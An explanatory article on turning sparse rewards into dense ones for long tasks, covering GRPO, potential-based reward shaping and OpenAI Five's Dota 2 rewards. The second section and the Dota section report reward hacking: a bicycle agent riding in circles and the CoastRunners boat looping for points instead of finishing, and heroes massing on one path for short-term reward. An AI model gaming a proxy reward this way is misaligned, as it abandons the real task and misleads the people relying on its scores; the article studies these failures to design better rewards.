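# Turning sparse rewards into dense ones in long tasks: milestones, proxies and hierarchies

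## Why one reward at the end of a long task teaches so little

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without being shown the right action. The system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play Go and Atari games and, since 2022, to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

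How well a system learns from rewards depends heavily on when they come. A game that adds points for every target hit gives a learner feedback within seconds, but a long-horizon task takes many dependent actions before anyone knows how it turned out. For example, the natural reward for repairing a large program is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and that number may arrive after hundreds of actions. Such a reward is called sparse because it is zero almost everywhere. A dense reward gives information at many points of an attempt, or grades attempts by degree. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for ways to turn sparse rewards into dense ones without teaching the system to do something other than the task.

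### Policies, rollouts and returns

At each step, a reinforcement learner is in some state, picks an action and moves to a new state, sometimes receiving a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. In a language model, the network is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). When the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading their results, it is often easier to treat a whole turn as the action, such as a command and the reasoning that led to it.

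One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

On a long task, discounting can shrink the final reward to almost nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 when it is 100 steps ahead and about 0.00004 when it is 1,000 steps ahead.

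The value function gives the return the learner can expect from a state if it follows its current policy. In chess, the reward comes only when the game ends, but a winning position has a high value before then. An accurate value function would make learning much easier, because the change in value after each move would show immediately whether the move had helped. But the learner has to estimate values from rewards, so sparse rewards also leave it with little data for learning the value function.

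### Finding a success, and finding its cause

A single reward at the end of a long task causes problems both before and after the learner first succeeds. The first problem is exploration. Until an attempt succeeds, every attempt returns 0, so the learner cannot tell which attempts were better. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives the number of possible action sequences as $|A|^T$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions available at each turn and $T$ is the number of turns. With four choices per turn, there are about a million sequences over ten turns and about a trillion over twenty. The problem is worse for language agents because their actions are pieces of text. Two commands with the same meaning but different wording count as separate actions, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

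Once the learner succeeds, it still has to work out which of its actions earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delay and sparsity as separate obstacles to it, because an action's influence looks weak when the reward it determined comes much later, even if other rewards are plentiful.

Language agents have made the delay between an action and its reward very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, reports that a model typically uses about 500 tokens on an easy mathematics problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more on a hard competition problem. An agent that works over 10 to 100 turns routinely uses 100,000 to 500,000. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, agents averaged about 64 turns. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 causes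 such a rollout to fail, the dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

Zhang defines an action's credit by comparing it with an alternative taken from exactly the same state. The system continues many times after each, and the credit is the average difference in final reward. This requires new rollouts for every action examined and an environment that can be rewound, which a live website usually can't be. Old logs are a poor substitute because the same data can support opposite conclusions. Zhang constructs a case in which the recorded text, actions and rewards are equally consistent with the action helping and with it doing harm.

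### GRPO and the groups that teach nothing

Most recent training of language-model agents relies on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO does without a value function. For each task the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and the algorithm measures each one against the rest of its group. The resulting score is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

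Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Working code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes every token in the rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If four of eight rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this bias: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all rollouts have the same outcome.

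If none of the eight succeeds, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. This is an all-fail group. It adds nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, and the computing time that went into its rollouts is lost. (A group in which all eight succeed also has zero advantage, but then the model has little left to learn from the task.)

In *TEV*, a project that builds long training tasks for agents, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate how often every rollout in a group fails. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $G$ fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 5%, that is 66% of groups. At a success rate of 1% it is 92%, and a group would need 69 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success. Hu and colleagues put the success rate of untrained open models on long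 tasks at roughly one in ten or lower. Some training pipelines discard all-fail groups and replace them with other tasks. This wastes little on short tasks, but on long ones it throws away most of the batch at the start of training, when the model most needs to learn.

Length pushes $p$ down fast. Suppose a task needs a certain number of correct steps in a row, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake is fatal:

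| Steps needed | Chance that a rollout succeeds | Share of all-fail groups, $G = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, so the true decline is less steep. But the model in the last row learns from only one group in twenty, even though it is exactly as skilled at each step as the model in the first row.

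A group of eight rollouts with one success provides little more signal than a group with none. The seven failures all get the same negative advantage, so a rollout that completed nine tenths of the work is treated the same as one that did nothing. Partial credit would distinguish the failures, but in a group with no successes, even a tiny bonus would determine the whole update.

### Why the whole rollout gets one score

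In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, the AI researcher Eric Jang (2026) explains why it is normal to give all the tokens in a rollout the same score, even when there are 100,000 of them. The simplest training rule, called REINFORCE, computes the change to the model that would make each token more likely, multiplies that change by a score, and adds up the results. One version treats the whole rollout as a single action and scores every token by the total reward. Another treats each token as an action and scores it by only the rewards that come after it. When the only reward comes at the end, every token is followed by the same total reward, so the two versions are the same calculation. Splitting the rollout into smaller actions therefore doesn't help unless there are also rewards along the way.

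When there are rewards along the way, the token-by-token version is better because it leaves out rewards earned before each token, which that token cannot have influenced and which only add noise. Jang had said the reverse on a podcast and wrote the note to correct it. Such rewards are hard to get, because whether the tests pass or the answer is valid depends on the finished text, and scores for single tokens are often wrong. Laboratories therefore score the whole rollout and give all its tokens the same advantage.

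A single reward at the end of a long task gives a noisy estimate of which way to adjust the model. Jang counts the terms in the variance of this estimate. A rollout of $T$ tokens contributes $T$ terms for individual tokens and $T(T-1)/2$ for how pairs of tokens vary together. For 1,000 tokens that is about half a million pairs, and for 10,000 tokens about 50 million. In the worst case, the variance therefore grows with the square of the length. It grows more slowly when the tokens vary more or less independently, because the pair terms largely cancel.

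### Bits per token

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, approached the same problem by counting information in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text and sees the right answer every time. Ord estimates that each answer provides at most 16 bits of information. For most of pre-training, about 3 bits is more realistic, because the model can already partly predict the next token.

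A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per rollout. Reasoning models in 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem, so the reward provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord assumes about a million output tokens per rollout, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. The million-token figure is a guess, since laboratories seldom publish such numbers, but the reward would still provide very little information per token if the figure were ten times too high or too low.

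As Ord notes, a rollout yields a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. By the standard formula for the information in a yes-or-no event, a 5% success rate gives about 0.29 bits per rollout on average, and a 1% success rate gives about 0.08.

Ord also points out that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, whereas much of the text on the internet has very little value, so a few bits about success may be more useful than a great many about hastily written comments. The figures are also upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training. Models trained with reinforcement learning have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the method clearly works. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills in depth but generalizes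 poorly beyond the training tasks. The ratio of a million to one is therefore a bad measure of the two methods' relative usefulness. It is a better guide to what happens within reinforcement learning as tasks lengthen, because the bits are still about whether the attempt succeeded, and each one takes more tokens to obtain.

Grading attempts by degree instead of pass or fail would let each reward carry more information. A reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits, but even that would be a large improvement on 0.08.

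### What length does by itself

If these arguments are right, a longer task should be harder to train on even when no single step is harder. Ordinary tasks cannot test this, because long ones tend to be harder in other ways too. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) therefore built tasks that had the same decision rules and required the same reasoning, but differed in how many actions a solution took. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, which they attribute to the problems of exploration and credit assignment described above.

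Kim and colleagues then effectively shortened the tasks in two ways. They let the agent bundle several steps into a single action, such as filling in three Sudoku cells per turn instead of one, and they broke the goal into subgoals. They report that both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could also often solve longer ones without further training.

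WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026) gives more detail, though it is a machine-written digest of the study and less authoritative than the paper. According to the digest, training collapsed on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells when the agent filled one cell at a time. With the shortened horizon, a model trained on puzzles of that size solved some with 45 empty cells. The subgoals were parts of the puzzle that a program could check, such as a completed three-by-three box. The gain did not extend to puzzles that required a solving technique absent from training. That fits with how errors compound, since a model that makes fewer mistakes per step gets further along a chain of familiar steps but has no particular advantage on an unfamiliar step.

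Training can also make rollouts longer than necessary. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compared GRPO with another training method on Sudoku tasks, with a reward only for a finished puzzle. As training went on, the GRPO agent took more and more turns beyond the minimum needed to solve the puzzle, while the other agent stayed close to that minimum. A pass-or-fail reward is the same for a roundabout solution as for a direct one, so it doesn't discourage extra turns.

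Some developers now lengthen tasks gradually. *Long-MDR* (2026), a system for training research agents, starts with a small allowance of tool calls and raises it to 75 turns as the model improves, on the grounds that extra turns early in training mostly prolong failing attempts. A short allowance helps only if a weak model can finish some version of the task within it. Many tasks have no such version, so the extra signal has to come from within the long attempt.

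There are three main ways to give a learner more frequent rewards. Milestones are intermediate states that can be checked, such as a finished box of a Sudoku, and the learner earns a reward for reaching each one. Proxies are measurable quantities that tend to go with success, such as captured pieces in chess, and the learner earns a reward as they rise. A theorem from 1999 sets out when such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Hierarchies divide the task between levels, so that a manager sets subgoals and a worker earns rewards for reaching them.

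## A simulated bicycle, a racing boat and the rule for harmless bonuses

An obvious way to help a learner through a long task is to supplement the outcome reward with bonuses for progress, which researchers call reward shaping. The name comes from behavioural psychology, where a trainer teaches an animal a complicated act by first rewarding rough attempts at it. With reward shaping, however, a learner may get more reward by collecting bonuses than by doing the task.

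### Two learners that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal 1,000 metres away. The program had to keep the bicycle upright while steering it to the goal, and it started again after each fall. In 151 early attempts, the longest ride covered 7 metres, so a reward for reaching the goal would have given the program nothing to learn from at that stage.

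Randløv and Alstrøm therefore also rewarded the program for driving towards the goal, but they did not penalize it for driving away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the part that led away. Circling also made balancing easier, because a bicycle is very stable on a circle of the right size.

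OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a boat raced, and trained a program to maximize it. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

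The bicycle's designers had added their bonus to a reward for the real outcome, while the boat was rewarded only for a proxy for the outcome. But both learners could earn the same bonus repeatedly by returning to where they had been before.

### Why circling pays

A very small task can reproduce the problem. A corridor has four squares in a row, labelled A, B, C and Goal. The learner starts at A and moves one square forwards or backwards at each step. Entering Goal earns an outcome reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the goal is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, since the reward comes on the third step.

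Now add a bonus of 1 for every forward step, with no penalty for stepping back. Walking straight to the goal is worth

$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times (1 + 1) = 3.52$$

A learner that steps from A to B and back again forever earns the bonus on every other step, which is worth

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

Circling is now the better policy, so a better learning algorithm would only settle on it more reliably.

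Penalizing the learner by 1 for every backward step nearly solves the problem, but the loop is still worth about 0.53. The penalty always arrives one step after the bonus, so it counts for only 0.9 as much, and each lap leaves a small gain. The bonus has to take the discount factor into account to remove that gain completely.

### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that does this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that says how promising the state is. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, in addition to any ordinary reward, the bonus

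$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The learner gets a positive bonus for moving to a much more promising state and loses what it gained if it moves back. Ng and colleagues proved that the bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses, as long as any state that ends the attempt has a potential of zero.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

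$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each state in the middle contributes its potential twice, with a plus sign when the learner arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel, making this a telescoping sum. If the attempt ends in a state with zero potential, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If it never ends, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

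The total therefore depends only on where the learner started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. If moves have random results, this is true for every possible path and so also for the average. Klassen (2016) points out in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a policy slightly worse than the best with the bonus is worse by the same amount without it, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

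In the corridor, suppose that A, B, C and Goal have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0. The bonuses compare as follows:

| Move | Bonus for every forward step | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| C to Goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

On the way to the goal, the potential-based bonuses add up to $0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.81 \times 2 = 0$. One lap from A to B and back gives $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. With the outcome reward included, the route to the goal totals 0.81 and the lap totals 0.

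Both proxies and milestones can serve as potentials. Ng and colleagues tested a proxy on a grid where the learner had to reach the opposite corner and lost 1 point per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They roughly estimated the points the learner would still lose as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential.

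They also tested a version in which the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps the whole task takes, the potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

It starts at $-0.9t$ and rises by $0.2t$ with each flag. Each flag is a milestone, and the learner can earn that flag's bonus only once because the state records which flags the learner already has.

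The theorem guarantees that the bonuses don't change which behavior is best under the original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. It would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling in the lagoon, because the score was the whole reward and circling was a good way to score. The designers would first have had to add a reward for finishing and stop rewarding the targets. They could then have used distance along the course as a potential.

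### Harmless in one task or in all of them

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without the potential-based form leads to a worse policy in at least one task. A designer who uses such a bonus therefore has to know something about the task to be sure that the bonus is safe.

For example, shrinking the bonus for forward steps in the corridor from 1 to 0.1 makes it harmless, because the loop is then worth 0.53 and reaching the goal is worth 1.08. But if the outcome reward is 0.2 instead of 1, reaching the goal is worth only 0.43, which is less than the loop. Potentials would be safe in both versions, and the designer would not need to know the size of the outcome reward.

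Within a single task, many other bonuses can be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues prove that every non-trivial environment has harmless bonuses that do not fit the potential-based form used in earlier work.

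### Shaping changes how fast a system learns

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained how the bonuses can help even though they always cancel. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. After every move, the algorithm corrects one entry a little.

Wiewiora compared two learners of this kind. One receives potential-based bonuses, and the other receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every table entry for state $s$. If both go through the same experiences, they make exactly the same corrections. The first learner's corrections include the bonus, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The second learner's corrections include the same amount because each one subtracts the estimate for the old state, which contains $\Phi(s)$, from the discounted estimate for the new state,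 which contains $\Phi(s')$.

The two tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best. Nearly all the usual methods of choosing actions depend only on how the estimates compare, so with these methods the two learners behave identically. When the states fit in a table, the designer can skip the bonuses and start with better estimates.

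A potential is thus a set of first guesses at the value of each state, which experience then corrects. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With it, the best move always earns exactly 0 and every worse move earns less. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain that good shaping speeds up learning by focusing exploration on a critical part of the task.

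Bad initial estimates can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that if the estimates start too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a task without randomness, estimates that start too high avoid this, because each action looks worse once the learner has tried it, so the learner moves on to actions it hasn't tried.

Even the ideal potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used it on a 25-by-25 grid with different starting Q-values. Learners that started with all Q-values at 1 or at −1 did not settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. A learner that started at 0 improved quickly but took much longer to become steady, and starting at 0.01 avoided this delay. When the estimates start at −1, almost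 any action the learner tries is better than expected, so it keeps repeating poor ones.

The size of the potentials matters too. In the corridor, the step from C to Goal earns an outcome reward of 1 and a bonus of −2, so the learner's first visit to the goal looks like a loss. The direct route is still the best policy, but the learner may avoid the goal until its estimates reflect that. Potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0 would leave a gain of 0.4 on the last step. Discounting can also turn slow progress into a loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a learner at a potential of 50 has to gain more than about 0.5 in one move to earn a positive bonus.

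Müller and Kudenko fit the bonuses to the starting estimates by adding the same constant to the potential of every state that does not end the attempt. This shifts the bonus for each ordinary move by the same small amount. But states that end the attempt must keep a potential of zero, so the bonus for moving into one shifts by the full size of the constant. With $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the bonus for every ordinary move by 0.01 adds 1 to the bonus for any ending, good or bad. The learner may then rush to end the attempt, or avoid ending it if the shift goes the other way. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less useful when attempts are short or when how they end matters a great deal.

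Designers can also use another model to judge how close a state is to the goal. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give pairs of pictures from a simulated robot task to a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, and ask it which picture is closer to the goal. They train a potential on its answers and cap it at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal always earns something. The robots learned faster in two sets of simulated tasks.

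For this, Müller and Kudenko use small models that need little compute, and they accept some wrong answers. If the model's answers were the reward itself, the robot could learn the wrong task from the mistakes. They argue that when the answers are used as a potential, mistakes only reduce how much shaping speeds up learning. That may be too optimistic, because Wiewiora's result implies that a bad enough potential could make learning slower than with no shaping.

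### Attempts that end with potential left over

The proof depends on the remainder $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ being zero when an attempt ends. Suppose the corridor has a trapdoor next to C that ends the attempt without a reward. The designer sets the potential of Goal to zero but gives the trapdoor a potential of 2, the same as C, because it is just as close to the goal. A learner that falls through the trapdoor on its third step collects $0.9^3 \times 2 \approx 1.46$ in bonuses, more than the 0.81 for reaching the goal.

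Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that the same condition applies to attempts that a step limit cuts short. Unless the last state before the cut-off also counts as having zero potential, a learner can gain extra reward by being in a promising state when time runs out.

Meeting this condition can make the bonus useless in GRPO, which scores whole rollouts against each other. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so if training adds up their rewards without discounting, a correct potential-based bonus changes every total by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Subtracting the group's mean then removes the bonus, and a group in which every rollout fails still provides no learning signal. Potentials can help only if the algorithm uses the reward at each step, or if the designer gives up the guarantee by keeping the terminal potential, as one method for coding tasks does.

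### Potentials that depend on what the learner does

The original theorem assumes that the potentials stay fixed, but many newer methods revise them during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews these methods and the theory behind them. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that potentials can change without affecting the best policy if each bonus uses the old state's potential from when the learner arrived there, because the plus and minus terms then still cancel.

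The vision-language method relies on this result because it keeps retraining its potential. After each round, it also recalculates the bonuses for all its stored experience so that old and new potentials do not mix. Bahrpeyma cautions that theory offers little guidance on how changing bonuses interact with stored experience and with neural networks that estimate values.

Bonuses are harder to keep harmless when the potential depends on the learner's own choices. They are harmless only if the expected amount left after cancelling, counted from any step onwards, does not depend on the action taken at that step, a condition that Forbes and colleagues make explicit. The methods they build on also require that a bonus not depend on later actions. A potential computed from the learner's current policy can break these conditions, and one such potential failed in the household tasks covered later.

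### Turning any advice into a potential

Saying which actions are good is often easier than giving every state a number. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into potentials. Their method learns a potential $\Phi(s, a)$ for each pair of state and action, adjusting it until the change in potential from one step to the next matches the advice. They claimed that starting all potentials at zero was enough to leave the best policy unchanged.

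Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in the proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The amount left after cancelling is minus the current potential, $-\Phi_t(s, a)$, and the starting value of zero is correct only for the first step. The current potential differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

To test this, Behboudian and colleagues used a two-by-two grid and an adviser that rewarded every move away from the goal. The learner never settled on the shortest route, even when they let it explore much more. Adding the current potential back when choosing actions fixed this, but the corrected method learned more slowly than a learner without advice, even when the advice was good. The potentials kept changing, so the correction no longer matched the bonuses the learner had received earlier, and it discouraged the moves the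 adviser recommended.

They then proposed a simpler method called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. It leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice only to bias the learner's choice of actions. The bias starts at full strength and fades to zero before training ends, so bad advice cannot affect the final policy. PIES found the shortest route despite the bad adviser, and with good advice it sped up learning on a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task. In the two-by-two grid, however, the best fading period was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who did not know whether the advice was good would find it harder to choose.

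Preserving the best policy can also make a bonus less useful. Forbes and colleagues tested PIES and two potential-based methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where researchers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One of the potential-based methods gives the learner these bonuses throughout an attempt, then subtracts them all at the last step. None of the three methods did better than the plain bonus, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

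Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, did outperform the plain bonus. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are best, and then only enough to prevent that. The ideal version uses the exact value of each action under the best policy. In practice, a learner has only its own estimates, and when rewards are rare, those estimates are poor early in training.

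## Dota 2: hand-written proxies for winning a game

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from hand-written bonuses that were not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience, for example by killing computer-controlled soldiers called creeps.

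*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the system. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. They learned by self-play, playing their current version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acted 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game, whereas a game of chess usually takes about 80 moves and a game of Go about 150.

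### Rewards for what good players count

Team members who knew the game wrote the reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes later. Besides winning, it covered twenty other events and quantities, mostly ones that players already watch to judge how a game is going. These are some of the weights:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
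| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Regaining all of one's health | 2 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |

The weight for killing an enemy hero is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are already rewarded. Without the penalty, kills would count for too much. Two thirds of the reward for destroying a building arrives gradually as it loses health and the rest when it falls, so even an unfinished attack earns something.

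Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero earns a reward for gaining gold and keeps that reward when the gold is spent or lost, so the bonuses don't cancel as changes in a potential would. The health reward is closer to a potential, because a hero who takes damage loses the reward it earned for healing.

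### Three corrections

The developers then adjusted these raw rewards in three ways. First, they subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. In self-play the same network controls both sides, so without this step both teams could have earned high rewards by collecting gold and not fighting each other. After the subtraction, if every hero on the map gains 100 gold, each one's reward is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Stopping an enemy from destroying a tower also becomes worth about as much as destroying one.

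The second correction deals with time. Heroes become so powerful late in a game that they can kill many creeps at one stroke, so most of the raw reward comes near the end, and training would have neglected the opening. The developers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

$$0.6^{\,t / 10}$$

where $t$ is the number of minutes played. A unit of gold counts for 60% of its original value after 10 minutes and about 10% after 45. Because the reward for winning does not shrink, it also becomes more important relative to the proxies as the game goes on.

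The third correction, which the developers called team spirit, decides how far heroes share their rewards. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

where $\tau$ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, worth 3 points, while the other four earn nothing. The average is 0.6, and the 3 points divide as follows:

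| Team spirit | Hero who gained the gold | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Full sharing matches the real aim, since the team wins or loses together. But it rewards each hero for what its teammates did, which makes it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. The developers therefore started team spirit at 0.3, so that heroes first learned to fight individually, and raised it to 1 during training. In small experiments on early training, training reached the lowest skill levels fastest with a team spirit of 0, and somewhat higher levels fastest with 0.5. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later on, but these experiments did not run long enough to test that.

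### Moving the horizon towards the win

Berner and colleagues express the discount factor as a horizon in seconds of game time,

$$H = \frac{T}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $T$ is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds. A reward one horizon ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. During training they lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds, which greatly changes the present value of the 5 points for a win 20 minutes ahead:

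| Horizon | Discount factor | Present value of the win |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 0.00000001 |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.006 |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.18 |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 1.2 |

At the start of the game, the win is worth about as much as one unit of gold with a 180-second horizon, and about 200 units with an 840-second horizon. So early in training the system learned almost entirely from proxies a minute or so away, and the win began to influence earlier decisions only once the system could play.

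To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with several different ones. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original agent, with smaller gains between 360 and 720 seconds. Extending the horizon past 360 seconds may not have been necessary, though. A second agent, called Rerun, trained from scratch on the final version of the game, with its horizon raised only to 360 seconds and its team spirit only to 0.8. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

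### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment without proxies, in which the only reward was for winning or losing. They set the horizon to one hour because the result would have been beyond the baseline's 180-second horizon for most of the game. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80% of games.

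The researchers were surprised that the agent reached a rating of 155, enough to consistently beat a hand-coded program rated at about 100. But it needed far more games than the agent with shaped rewards to reach the same skill. It also played the opening worse than the later fights, which fits the credit-assignment problem, since the opening is furthest from the only reward. The version that beat the world champions was rated 254, but it had vastly more training, so the experiment doesn't show how good an agent rewarded only for winning would become in a full-sized run.

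An earlier test on a one-against-one version of the game gave a similar result. In a post introducing the five-player system, OpenAI (2018) reported that an agent rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly and partly stalled on the way. It reached semi-professional level, with a rating of 70 on that version's separate scale, while the best agent with shaped rewards reached 90. In both versions the proxies mainly saved time, but time was a serious constraint at this scale because the full system trained for ten months.

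### Results, and where the proxies fell short

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 championship, in August 2018. It won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams from October onwards, ending with a 2–0 victory over the world champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but without them the rate is 99%. The matches used a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules chose the items the heroes bought.

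The proxies sometimes conflicted with winning. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together on one of the map's three main paths and fight whoever came. This earned more in the short term but gave up the resources on the other two paths. So the developers assigned heroes to paths at random and penalized them for leaving, although this made little difference in a later test.

During debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the altered system won about 55% of games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because it optimized the shaped reward, which stayed about the same.

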